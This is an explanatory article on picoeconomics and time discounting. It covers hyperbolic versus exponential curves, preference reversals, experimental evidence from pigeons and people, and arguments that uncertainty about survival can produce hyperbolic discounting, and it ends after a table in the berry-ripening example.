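# Picoeconomics and bargaining between successive selves over time

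## What does it mean to treat a person as a series of selves?

Picoeconomics is the study of how a person's conflicting motives interact when each is strongest at a different time. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie coined the name. Microeconomics studies bargaining among people and firms, and Ainslie wanted a word for something like bargaining on a smaller scale, inside one person. His online overview, Picoeconomics, explains the term as "micro-micro-economics".

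Suppose a woman sets her alarm at eleven at night for six the next morning because she wants a quiet hour to work. At six she switches it off and sleeps until eight, when she wakes up annoyed with herself. She did not change her mind because of anything she learned overnight, since she already knew at eleven that the bed would be warm and she would be tired. Some people who do this probably never much wanted the hour, but that does not explain why others put the clock on the far side of the room, which the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) lists among the "little tricks we play on ourselves". They expect to want to stay in bed, and act at night to make that harder.

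The conflict is between the woman at eleven at night and the woman at six in the morning. Each is a momentary self, which means the person making choices at one moment with the preferences she has then. A life is a long series of these successive selves, and each has control only during its own moment, so the woman at eleven can move the clock, but the woman at six decides whether to get up.

### Three discount formulas

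The usual explanation for why her preferences shift on schedule starts with delay discounting, the tendency for a reward's present value to fall as the wait for it gets longer. Experimenters study it by asking people to choose between a smaller-sooner reward and a larger-later one. A discount function gives each delay t a weight D(t), with D(0) = 1, so a reward of amount A at delay t has present value V = A × D(t).

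Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion for every unit of delay:

V = A × δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1.

At δ = 0.9 per year, a car worth 20,000 today is worth 18,000 if it comes in a year and 16,200 if it comes in two. Compound interest works the same way. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an agent who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. So it is safer to think of the amounts in such examples as satisfaction than as cash.

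Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls fast at short delays and slowly at long ones:

V = A / (1 + k × t), where k measures impatience.

With k = 1 per day, the weights for today and the next three days are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The first day of waiting halves the reward's value, while extending a wait from 30 days to 31 reduces the remaining value by about 3 percent. Ainslie compares the effect to walking down a street, where a low building begins to hide a taller one behind it as we approach. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), lists a few versions of the formula. Ainslie proposed 1/t in 1975, which makes a reward available right now infinitely valuable. The versions of Richard Herrnstein (1981) and James Mazur (1987) avoid this by adding 1 to the denominator. Whether people and animals really discount this way is a contested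 empirical question.

Economists mostly use a simpler substitute, β–δ discounting. Everything later than now takes an extra factor β below 1, on top of ordinary exponential discounting:

V = A if the reward is immediate, and V = A × β × δ^t if it is not.

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced β–δ discounting in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. Jon Elster applied it to a single person in 1979, and David Laibson's papers made it popular in the 1990s. It is easy to work with and captures the jump between "now" and "later", but Ainslie thinks one jump is not enough. He reports that people often prefer $50 in 3 months to $100 in 2 years and 3 months, yet do not prefer $50 in 4 years to $100 in 6 years. A hyperbolic discount curve can produce this pattern. β–δ discounting cannot, unless "now" is stretched to cover three months, because the rewards are two years apart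 in both choices and none is immediate.

### The same choice judged on Monday and on Tuesday

Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate the conflict with a numerical example. On Monday, a man considers a choice he will make on Tuesday, between receiving 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. He discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so he multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + days of delay). On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 8 to him, while the 30 is two days away and worth 10, so he hopes he will wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is a day away and worth 15, so he takes the 16.

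This is a preference reversal, a switch from the larger-later to the smaller-sooner reward that happens only because both have come nearer. If we treat time as continuous, the switch comes a seventh of a day (just under three and a half hours) before the 16 is due, when each reward is worth 14.

| Discounting | Monday: value of 16 and of 30 | Tuesday: value of 16 and of 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
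| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | Plans to wait, then takes 16 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 8 and 7.5 | 16 and 15 | Plans to take 16, and does |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 9.6 and 10.8 | 16 and 18 | Plans to wait, and does |
| β–δ, β = 0.5 and δ = 1 | 8 and 15 | 16 and 15 | Plans to wait, then takes 16 |

An exponential discounter will not switch, whatever the value of δ, even if he is very impatient. On Monday he compares 16δ with 30δ². Dividing both by δ gives 16 and 30δ, which are the values he compares on Tuesday.

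In the first two rows of the table, the hyperbolic man and the man with δ = 0.5 have identical values on Tuesday, 16 against 15. They differ only on Monday, when the hyperbolic man gives Wednesday a weight of a third and the other man gives it a quarter. The hyperbolic man's trouble comes as much from his patience about distant rewards as from his impatience about near ones. His Monday self is no wiser than his Tuesday self, because it would also choose 16 immediately over 30 the next day.

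### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans intact

Suppose a person works out the best way to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the years ahead. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Robert Strotz (1955) asked whether she will follow her plan if she is free to reconsider it later and everything has turned out as she expected. He proved that, when the weight she gives to future utility depends only on how far away it is, she is sure to follow the plan only if she discounts exponentially. Such a person is time-consistent, which means that, without new information, her later selves want to carry out the plans her earlier selves made.

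A person deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 gives the two years weights D(1) and D(2). In 1957, the same person gives them weights D(0) and D(1). The two selves will agree about every possible pair of rewards only if the relative weight of the two years is the same from both dates, so D(2)/D(1) = D(1)/D(0). The same requirement applies to each later pair of years, so each additional year of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, δ. Since D(0) = 1, D(t) = δ^t, which is exponential discounting.

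When the ratios differ, the relative value of some pair of rewards falls between them. For the man who discounts at 1/(1 + days), D(1)/D(0) is 1/2 and D(2)/D(1) is 2/3. He will therefore prefer the later reward on Monday and the sooner one on Tuesday whenever the sooner reward is worth more than half but less than two-thirds of the later one. Rewards of 16 and 30 meet this condition, because 16 is 53 percent of 30.

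Weights tied to a calendar date rather than to delay can follow any pattern without upsetting a plan. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. If a man gives that date extra weight because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches. Frederick and colleagues caution that even someone who discounts exponentially will revise her plans if her discount rate changes, for example from 5 percent this year to 10 percent next year.

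How a person with inconsistent preferences acts depends on whether he foresees the inconsistency. A naive person expects his later selves to share his present preferences, while a sophisticated one predicts that they will not. Suppose someone offers our man 9 on Monday if he gives up Tuesday's choice. If he is naive, he refuses because he expects to wait for the 30, which is worth 10 to him on Monday. On Tuesday he then takes the 16, which on Monday was worth only 8. If he is sophisticated, he foresees taking the 16, so he accepts the 9. Without that offer, he would give up as much as 2 on Monday for a device that put the 16 out of his reach, since that is the difference between the 10 and the 8.

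Miller and Yampolskiy give a more everyday example. A naive person plays video games today and sincerely plans to clean his room tomorrow, then does the same the next day. A sophisticated person cleans half the room now, or promises his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night. Most people are probably somewhere between the two, though Frederick and colleagues found the behavioural evidence on this quite limited when they wrote.

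### Where the idea came from

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential discounting formula to economics in a five-page article in 1937. As Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, he was mainly interested in measuring utility and used choices over time as a means to do so. Samuelson noted that a person who discounts at a constant rate makes the same decision at each instant as she would have made at the start. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind. Economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. Eighteen years later, Strotz objected that he could see no reason why anyone should have "such a special discount function". He supposed that most of us are born overvaluing whatever is close in time and that parents and social pressure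 more or less train us out of it, but he offered no formula for how people discount before that training.

The formula came from animal psychology. In 1961 Herrnstein found that pigeons with two keys to peck divide their pecks in proportion to the food each key delivers, which psychologists call the matching law. Extended to delay, the law implies that a reward's value is inversely proportional to the wait. In the 1970s Ainslie built on this work and found that some pigeons would learn to peck a key whose only effect was to stop a smaller, sooner portion of food from becoming available later. Meanwhile Schelling, who was known for analysing threats and commitments between states, turned to people's dealings with themselves. His *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) collected tactics people use to control their own later behaviour, and his 1980 essay describes a company dining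 room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, just after breakfast, and served only what had been ordered. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) modelled the person as an organisation with one far-sighted planner and a series of short-sighted "doers", one for each period. Shefrin and Thaler published the model in 1981, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed it among Richard Thaler's main contributions when he won the economics prize. Ainslie's *Picoeconomics* (1992) combined the discount curve with the strategic analysis, and argued that successive selves can reach a kind of truce through personal rules, which are resolutions that cover a whole class of choices. His *Breakdown of Will* (2001) began as a summary of that book, suggested by an editor, and became a simpler restatement with new material.

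### How literally to take the selves

These writers do not agree on how many selves there are. Schelling has two, alternately in command. Shefrin and Thaler have a planner and as many doers as there are periods. For Strotz the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and Ainslie prefers to speak of a population of competing "interests", each made up of the habits of mind that a particular reward has trained. If the selves were things one could find and count, this would be an embarrassment. It is harmless if "self" is a modelling device, a way of keeping track of which preferences are in charge at which time. Frederick and colleagues say that such models are "probably best viewed as metaphors", and Schelling, in a lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, declined to commit himself on whether there really are two selves. His point was that people cope with losing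 command of themselves in much the way they would handle a second person. The 16-or-30 example needs even less than that. It needs one man with one discount function, who looks at the same two rewards from two different days. (Some philosophers do hold that a person's later selves are in part other people, but none of the arithmetic depends on it.)

The device also leaves open which self's preference should prevail. Shefrin and Thaler raise this problem for Strotz with the example of a man who shops at three in the afternoon, when he prefers fish for dinner, but knows he always prefers meat at dinner time. Strotz's reasoning seems to recommend buying fish, because that is what the man wants when he shops, yet he would probably be disappointed at dinner. Another man always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good, but would order the right amount by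 telephone at three. His preferences also change predictably, but in his case it seems sensible to follow the earlier one. Shefrin and Thaler conclude that binding oneself in advance is rational only if the earlier preference is also, in some sense, the "right" one. They think Strotz assumed this without building it into his model.

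## Do people and animals discount the future hyperbolically?

Miller and Yampolskiy's hypothetical man plans on Monday to wait for 30 but takes 16 on Tuesday because they gave him a hyperbolic discount function. Whether real people and animals have one is a question for experiments, and the first good evidence came from hungry pigeons.

### Pigeons and grain

In an experiment that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green published in 1972, pigeons could peck one key for two seconds' access to grain immediately, or another for four seconds' access after a four-second wait. They always took the small portion. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. One led, after a delay of T seconds, to the same two options. The other led, after the same delay, to only the large delayed portion. When T was short, the pigeons pecked the key that led to both options and then took the small portion,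 but when T was long, they pecked the key that led to only the large one.

Hyperbolic discounting predicts the switch. Suppose k is 1 per second and four seconds of grain is worth twice as much as two. With no pause, the small portion is worth 2 and the large one 4/5. With a pause of 12 seconds, they are worth 2/13 and 4/17, so the large one is worth more. The two are equal when the pause is 3 seconds.

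In an experiment published in 1974, Ainslie tested whether pigeons would learn to block a later temptation. The birds got a small portion at once if they pecked a key and a larger one later if they didn't, and most of them pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Earlier in the trial, he offered a key of another colour that blocked this temptation. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked the blocking key, but not when it prevented nothing, so its colour alone didn't explain their pecking. In *Annotated Bibliography*, Ainslie admits that only a minority learned to do this, but he takes their robust learning as proof that these birds were motivated to forestall their own future behaviour.

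Pigeons will also accept a weaker kind of commitment. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose in advance to be punished for taking the smaller-sooner reward. They could still take it, and sometimes did, like someone who promises to pay his roommate $1,000 if he doesn't clean the room and then plays video games instead.

*Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) provides the clearest demonstration of preference reversal. Six pigeons chose between two seconds of grain after a delay of D seconds and four seconds of grain after D + 4. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird chose, so taking the small portion did not bring the next meal sooner. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over 11 months. When D was a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the small portion. As D rose towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the large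 one. When Ainslie and Herrnstein lowered D again, four birds returned to the small portion and two kept choosing the large one, so a bird's choice seems to depend on its history as well as the current delays.

A reversal rules out exponential discounting at a single fixed rate, but it does not determine the shape of the curve. To find the shape, James Mazur devised the adjusting-delay procedure, which he reported in 1987. A pigeon chooses between a small portion of food after a fixed delay and a large portion after an adjustable one. The apparatus lengthens the adjustable delay if the bird keeps choosing the large portion and shortens it if the bird keeps choosing the small one, until the bird is roughly indifferent. Mazur repeated this with different fixed delays and plotted the large portion's delay at indifference against the small portion's.

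As *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* explains, the slope of that line separates the formulas. If r is the ratio of the large reward to the small one, hyperbolic discounting implies

delay of large = r × delay of small + (r − 1)/k.

An exponential discounter needs the same gap between the two delays however long they are, so the slope is 1. Ainslie's original 1/t formula gives a line through the origin with a slope of r. Mazur's birds produced slopes above 1 and intercepts above 0, which is a large part of why researchers settled on the version with 1 in the denominator.

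### From seconds to months

The best-known human counterpart is Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), in which people chose between two delayed rewards as the delays varied. Of 36 participants, 34 switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both delays shrank. Leonard Green and colleagues found the same switch in 1994 with hypothetical sums, such as $20 versus $50.

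Pigeons' preferences reverse within seconds, though, while people's reverse over weeks or months. The same formula covers both only because its discount parameter, k, can take any value. Ainslie notes that people did not show the pattern when experimenters paid them small amounts of money during a single session, but did when the reward was relief from a loud noise, which they could enjoy immediately, as a pigeon enjoys grain.

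### How 27 questions give a value of k

Most studies of individual differences estimate k without testing for preference reversals. They usually use a questionnaire by Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel (1999), which PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)* reproduces in full. Each of its 27 items offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. One offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and another offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days.

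For each item there is one value of k at which a person would not care which she got. If V is the sum today, A the later sum and D the delay in days, then

k = (A/V − 1)/D.

This comes to 0.00016 for the $54 item, where only a very patient person would wait, and 0.25 for the $31 item, where anyone who isn't very impatient would. The items cover nine such levels, each with a small, a medium and a large reward.

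Suppose a woman turns down $27 today for $50 in 21 days (k = 0.041) but takes $54 today over $80 in 30 days (k = 0.016), and her other answers fit the same pattern. Her k lies between these two values, so the scorer takes their geometric mean, about 0.026, which implies that $100 a month from now is worth about $57 to her today. If her answers don't switch cleanly, the scorer picks the k that fits the most answers. The software package beezdiscounting's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire* includes a sample respondent with a k of 0.065, which fits 26 of the 27 answers.

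*Brief assessments of delay discounting* (2025) found that the questionnaire has high internal consistency even without the nine medium-sized items. But its results aren't evidence that people discount hyperbolically, because the scoring assumes they do. A man who discounts exponentially, by 2 percent per day, would switch at the same point as the woman above. All 27 of his answers would be consistent, and he would get the same k of 0.026. Every smaller reward on the list is available today, so the questionnaire doesn't test what either of them would choose if both rewards were further off.

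The value of k also depends on the size and kind of reward, so it is not a fixed trait. In Green and colleagues' data, k fell from 0.022 for a reward of $50 to 0.008 for $1,250. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reports that people's discount rates for health and for money correlate only weakly. In most of the studies it reviews, between 3 and 10 percent of people would rather have an illness sooner than later, perhaps to get it over with.

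### Why a hyperbolic curve does not prove a change of mind

Experimenters can test for three things. They can ask a person on a single day about rewards at various delays and check whether her answers fit a hyperbola. They can ask her again later and check whether she has changed her mind. Or they can check whether she wants to restrict her own later choice. Kirby and Herrnstein ran the first kind of test, varying the delays in their offers. A naive person, who doesn't foresee changing her mind, can reverse without wanting any restriction, yet writers often treat evidence for one of the three as evidence for the rest. All six of Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons reversed, but only three of Ainslie's ten pigeons learned to commit.

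Suppose someone makes three choices, each between $100 and $110 a week later. On 1 March, she chooses between $100 that day and $110 on 8 March. The same day, she also chooses between $100 on 29 March and $110 on 5 April. On 29 March, she makes the second choice again, but now the $100 is available immediately.

If her first two answers match, economists call her preferences stationary. If the second and third match, she is time-consistent. If the first and third match, she is time-invariant, meaning that she answers "today or next week?" the same way whenever she is asked. Any two of these properties imply the third, so a failure of stationarity implies inconsistency only if her preferences are time-invariant, and they may not be. She might take the $100 on 1 March because her rent is due, then wait for the $110 on 29 March, as she said she would. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the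 same point with a person who wants wine on one particular day. Strotz's birthday champagne is a similar example.

In *Time Consistency* (2015), the economist Yoram Halevy tested all three properties in one sequence of experiments. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. If exactly half of a group of 200 people were time-consistent and the other proportions held, 75 people would make non-stationary choices in a one-day test, but 25 of them would stick to their plans. The other 125 would make stationary choices, and 50 of them would later change their minds.

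A change of mind is not conclusive evidence either, since the person may have run short of money in the meantime. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) concludes that when people have trouble getting cash, neither a failure of stationarity nor a failure of consistency alone is enough to identify hyperbolic discounting.

### Other ways to get the same curve

Even the one-day curve may have other causes. Daniel Read pointed out in 2001 that most studies compare a short wait starting today with a long wait starting today. People could discount the long wait at a lower rate because its later months are far away, as hyperbolic discounting implies, or because the interval is long. Read compared a 24-month interval with the three eight-month intervals that make it up. People discounted more in total when he divided the interval, a pattern he called subadditive discounting. But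 they were no more patient about the later eight-month intervals than about the first. If that result holds generally, the apparent hyperbola comes from how people respond to the length of an interval, and there is no reason to expect them to change their minds as a date approaches.

Ariel Rubinstein (2003) proposed that people often don't discount at all when they answer these questions. They compare the two options feature by feature, and if the dates look similar, they decide by the amounts. A year from now looks much like a year and a day from now, but today looks different from tomorrow. This procedure produces the standard preference reversals without any discount curve. Rubinstein also devised choices for which his procedure and hyperbolic discounting predict different answers, and people's answers contradicted the hyperbolic predictions.

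*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) is the most thorough recent challenge. It argues that much of the hyperbolic pattern reflects mistakes, because it is hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. In the experiment, subjects valued payments that they would receive immediately, but that were described as shrinking by a fixed proportion a given number of times. The correct value therefore fell exponentially with the number of reductions, even though there was no delay.

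A made-up example shows how a hyperbola could still appear. If 50 shrinks by 4 percent per step, it is worth 48 after one step and about 4.3 after sixty. Someone who can't do the calculation might guess 45 and 20. Her first guess implies a loss of 10 percent per step, and her second only 1.5 percent. She seems very impatient over short delays and very patient over long ones, although the task involves no delay.

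Enke and colleagues found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in the timeless problems as in the real ones. The pattern was stronger among people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complex. Enke and Graeber (2021) had earlier found that such uncertainty helps explain why discounting often looks hyperbolic even when neither reward is immediate.

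Errors in arithmetic probably don't explain all hyperbolic discounting. A 2024 draft of *Complexity and Time* applied the hypothesis to measured discount rates in general, but the published version restricts it to discount rates over money. Pigeons choosing between portions of grain they have tasted thousands of times are not calculating compound interest. And a person who only miscalculates needs help with the calculation, but has no obvious reason to put anything out of her own reach.

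### Money and work

Money is an awkward reward for these experiments because people can save it or borrow against it. People may also choose a payment today because it seems more certain than an experimenter's promise to pay later.

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger tried to remove that last problem in 2012 by making earlier and later payments equally convenient and trustworthy. They had 97 students divide money between an earlier and a later date, and estimated a β of almost exactly 1, which means no extra preference for the present.

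Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Sprenger (2015) then ran a similar study with unpleasant work. Students divided tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. They chose in advance and again when the first date arrived, when they gave that day about 9 percent less work than they had planned. The estimated β was around 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money. This is better evidence for conflicting successive selves than any one-day questionnaire, since the same people revised their plans in the direction the theory predicts. Students with more of this bias were also more likely to want a commitment device.

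Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer later pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used Andreoni and Sprenger's method. On average people favoured the present, and the type of reward was the main source of differences between studies. They also found modest signs that researchers over-report present bias, and correcting for this weakened the contrast between money and other rewards. The contrast is probably real, but smaller than the published estimates suggest.

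### Can the curve predict when someone will reverse?

If people have stable hyperbolic discount curves, it should be possible to measure someone's curve and predict when her preference will reverse. *In search of the preference reversal zone* (Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill, 2022) reports a preregistered test of this with hypothetical money. The researchers first estimated each person's discount rates for £820 and for £1,000. They then used hyperbolic and exponential curves to calculate delays at which that person should choose the £1,000 while both sums were distant, but the £820 once it was immediate. An exponential curve can also produce reversals if a person discounts the smaller sum faster than the larger one.

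Very few of the 107 people reversed their preference where either curve predicted they would. Most took the £820 both times. Glautier and colleagues suspect that people do reverse, but at shorter delays. They had measured people's discount rates at delays averaging about four months and tested them at delays averaging four and a half years, and any fitted curve is likely to be less reliable that far beyond its data.

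Neither formula was clearly better. The hyperbola predicted the new choices better for most individuals. When Glautier and colleagues fitted all the choices together, a single-rate exponential curve did best overall, but a single-rate hyperbola best described slightly more individuals (42 against 36). Other researchers, including Andre Hofmeyr, Glenn Harrison and their colleagues, fitted adults' financial choices one person at a time and found that exponential curves did better for about half of them.

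### Ainslie's reply

Ainslie accepts that half of adults appear to discount exponentially when they choose between sums of money. Because animals and children discount hyperbolically, he presumes that these adults once did too, and that they have since learned to compensate without changing the underlying curve. A person who has learned to treat money as a banker would may still discount hyperbolically in other choices, such as whether to get out of bed.

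This reply risks being compatible with any result, because adults who don't appear to discount hyperbolically can be said to have learned to hide the curve. It does suggest that the curve should be visible with rewards that people have not learned to manage by financial rules. The results with loud noise and tedious work fit that prediction. But they also fit the simpler explanation that receiving money today is not the same as enjoying something today, so the results don't settle the matter in Ainslie's favour.

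Many lapses also don't depend on how soon a reward is available. Story and colleagues conclude that people often act against their intentions because of an external cue or a change in their motivational state. A smoker who lights up when a friend offers a cigarette may have been able to get one just as quickly an hour earlier. The hyperbolic formula contains amounts, delays and k, but no term for cues or motivational state.

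Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, drop the hyperbolic curve. In their model, people discount exponentially, but only as far ahead as they have imagined, and they ignore everything beyond that. A dieter who imagines only the next hour counts the dessert's full value but ignores her health. To produce preference reversals, Newall and Peacey also assume that a given stretch of time takes less attention to imagine when it is further away. When the dessert is a year away, the dieter can easily picture the months after it as well. When it is on the table, picturing the same number of months takes more effort, so she doesn't picture them all.

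Newall and Peacey's model is theoretical. Its most distinctive prediction is that simply thinking further ahead should help, whereas if hyperbolic discounting is the problem, people should restrict their own later choices. They cite some early studies in which prompting people to think about the future did improve their choices. They also cite a study that asked people to continue a story about a man thinking about his future. Heroin addicts looked ahead nine days on average, while a comparison group looked ahead 4.7 years. The gap is large, but it doesn't show which way the causation runs, since someone who cares little about distant years has little reason to imagine them.

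## Can uncertainty about survival justify hyperbolic discounting?

Hyperbolic discounting may be a reasonable response to the risk that a promised reward will be lost before it arrives. A debtor may default, an animal may raid the food store, or the person waiting may die. If that risk is the only reason to prefer a reward now, the right discount curve is the probability that the reward will still be available after each delay. Under some conditions, this curve is exactly a hyperbola.

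### From a hazard rate to a discount curve

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), describe a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. At any moment a flock of crows may arrive and eat them all. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they haven't come yet. If λ is constant and the bird knows it, the probability that the berries last until time t is

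S(t) = e^(−λt).

A bird that cares only about its expected food should multiply the value of the berries by S(t). This is exponential discounting, with δ = e^(−λ). If the berries survive each day with probability 0.9, δ is 0.9 per day.

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered an animal that faces a constant hazard but doesn't know how high it is. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that it thinks low hazards are more likely than high ones:

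p(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k).

As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, the animal should weight each possible hazard by the probability that it is the true one. The chance of surviving to t is therefore the average of all the curves e^(−λt), with weights p(λ):

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ.

The integrals run from zero to infinity. Since the integral of e^(−cλ) over that range is 1/c,

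S(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function. The parameter k, which otherwise measures impatience, is now the average hazard the animal expects.

A mixture of exponential curves with different rates is not exponential, because the slowest-falling curves make up more of the average as the delay grows. Suppose the berries survive each day with probability 0.9 or 0.5, and the bird thinks these equally likely. The average chance of surviving the first day is 70 percent, so one day's delay reduces their value by 30 percent. By day 10, the chance of survival is 35 percent if the daily probability is 0.9 and 0.1 percent if it is 0.5. Nearly all of the average now comes from the first case, so an eleventh day reduces the remaining value by only about 10 percent.

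Any uncertainty about a constant hazard makes the discount rate fall as the delay t grows, but the curve is an exact hyperbola only if the prior is exponential. If the animal thinks all hazards between 0 and m are equally likely, the curve is (1 − e^(−mt))/(mt). A gamma distribution, which is more flexible, gives 1/(1 + ct)^a, where a sets the distribution's shape and c its scale. When a = 1, the distribution is exponential and the curve is the ordinary hyperbola.

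### Are the hazards large enough?

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's proposal into two assumptions. The first is that people's subjective probability of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and the second is that they value the reward at its amount times that probability. Under these assumptions, people discount a delayed reward only because they think they are less likely to get it, not because they dislike waiting.

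This justification also requires a lot of distrust. The woman whose questionnaire answers gave a k of 0.026 per day would have to believe that a payment due in 38 days has only an even chance of reaching her. Death can't account for much of this distrust. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals.

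Human mortality also rises with age after childhood, whereas the argument works only if the expected hazard falls. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, argues that it can still fall if people don't know how frail they are, because each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. In the simplest version of his model, the expected hazard falls only if it starts out higher than the rate at which mortality grows with age. Adult mortality doubles roughly every eight years, or grows about 9 percent a year. A young adult would therefore have to start out expecting more than about a 9 percent annual chance of death, which is far too high.

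Doubt about whether someone will keep a promise is a more plausible source of risk. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that this doubt can make the effective discount rate decline with delay, even without hyperbolic time preference. Such doubt would also help explain why Andreoni and Sprenger found almost no extra preference for immediate money once they made early and late payments equally trustworthy.

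### Why updating removes the reversal

Suppose the man choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday has a k of 1 because he is unsure of the hazard. On Monday he values the rewards at 8 and 10, as before, and plans to wait. On Tuesday both rewards are still on offer, which is evidence of a low hazard, so he should revise his beliefs.

By Bayes' rule, his new belief in each λ is proportional to his old belief times the chance that the rewards would have survived for time s at that hazard:

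e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λs) = e^(−λ(1/k + s)).

This is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1/k + s), or k/(1 + ks). After one day, his expected hazard has fallen from 1 to 1/2. The 30 is now worth 30/(1 + 1/2) = 20 and the 16 is worth 16, so he waits, as he planned.

On Monday, both values include the same 1/2 chance that the rewards will survive until Tuesday. Once he knows they have survived, both values double, from 8 and 10 to 16 and 20, so their order can't change. Halevy proves more generally that someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule is time-consistent, whatever the pattern of hazards, provided that any further discounting is exponential.

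Dasgupta and Maskin make the same objection with an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, they want to put it off. Sozou's theory doesn't predict this change. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it predicts the opposite, because someone whose tax return has not gone away should discount the future less and be even more determined to do it on 1 April. Their claim is slightly too strong, because the gap between the two options grows, as it grows from 2 to 4 in the man's case, but their ratio stays the same.

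In Halevy's simplest example, promises are either real or worthless. Suppose a woman thinks a fifth are worthless. She takes $100 now over $110 next week, because a promise of $110 is worth only $88 to her. She also prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, because she doubts both equally. If the $100 is available four weeks later, she knows the promise was real and waits for the $110. She would look hyperbolic in a one-day test but keep to her plan, as some of Halevy's subjects did in his 2015 experiments.

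### When waiting teaches nothing

The man could still reverse if someone else took over the debt on Tuesday, with a new hazard drawn from the same distribution. He would learn nothing about the new hazard from the rewards' survival until then, so he would value the 30 at 15 and take the 16. But he would reverse only if the change surprised him. If he had expected it on Monday, he would have given the 30 a 1/2 chance of surviving each day, valued it at 7.5, and planned to take the 16 all along.

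He could also fail to update his estimate of the hazard. An animal might inherit the curve 1/(1 + kt) as a rule of thumb and apply it afresh each time it makes a choice. It would then reverse its preferences much as Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons did. But if the hazard is constant and unknown, this is a mistake, because on Tuesday the man would be giving up an expected 20 for 16. Sozou's argument might explain where the rule came from, but it can't justify using it this way.

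Public policy offers a different case in which the passage of time doesn't settle the uncertainty. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) uses the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate for cost-benefit analysis. Their answers averaged just under 4 percent a year, with a standard deviation of just under 3. Weitzman averaged the discount curves that these rates imply, as Sozou averaged survival curves. Even if each economist believes in a constant rate, the rate implied by the average curve falls over time. With a gamma distribution, a mean of exactly 4 percent and a standard deviation of exactly 3, the implied rate starts at 4 percent and falls to about 1.2 percent after a century.

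This matters for projects such as limiting climate change, whose benefits come late. In *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (2014), Gollier reports that Britain, France and Norway use the method for long-term policy, but he argues that no social preference within the standard expected-utility framework generally supports it. Halevy notes, following Omar Azfar, that Weitzman's framework also leads to time-inconsistent choices. Survival is evidence of a low hazard, but a government's survival to 2050 doesn't show which economists were right. If the government restarts the averaging from that year, it will want to revise its old plans.

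### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin found a kind of uncertainty that does produce reversals. In their model, the bird is unsure when the fruit will ripen as well as whether the crows will come. It can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. Blackberries are worth more but usually ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 15 and due on day 20. Seen from day 0, each fruit has a 4 percent chance of ripening on any given day before its due date. The crows' hazard is 0.1 per day. If neither fruit has ripened and the crows haven't come, the expected values are:

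| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries | Better bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | Blackberries |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | Blackberries |
| 6 | 7.0 | 6.9 | Raspberries |
| 9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | Raspberries |

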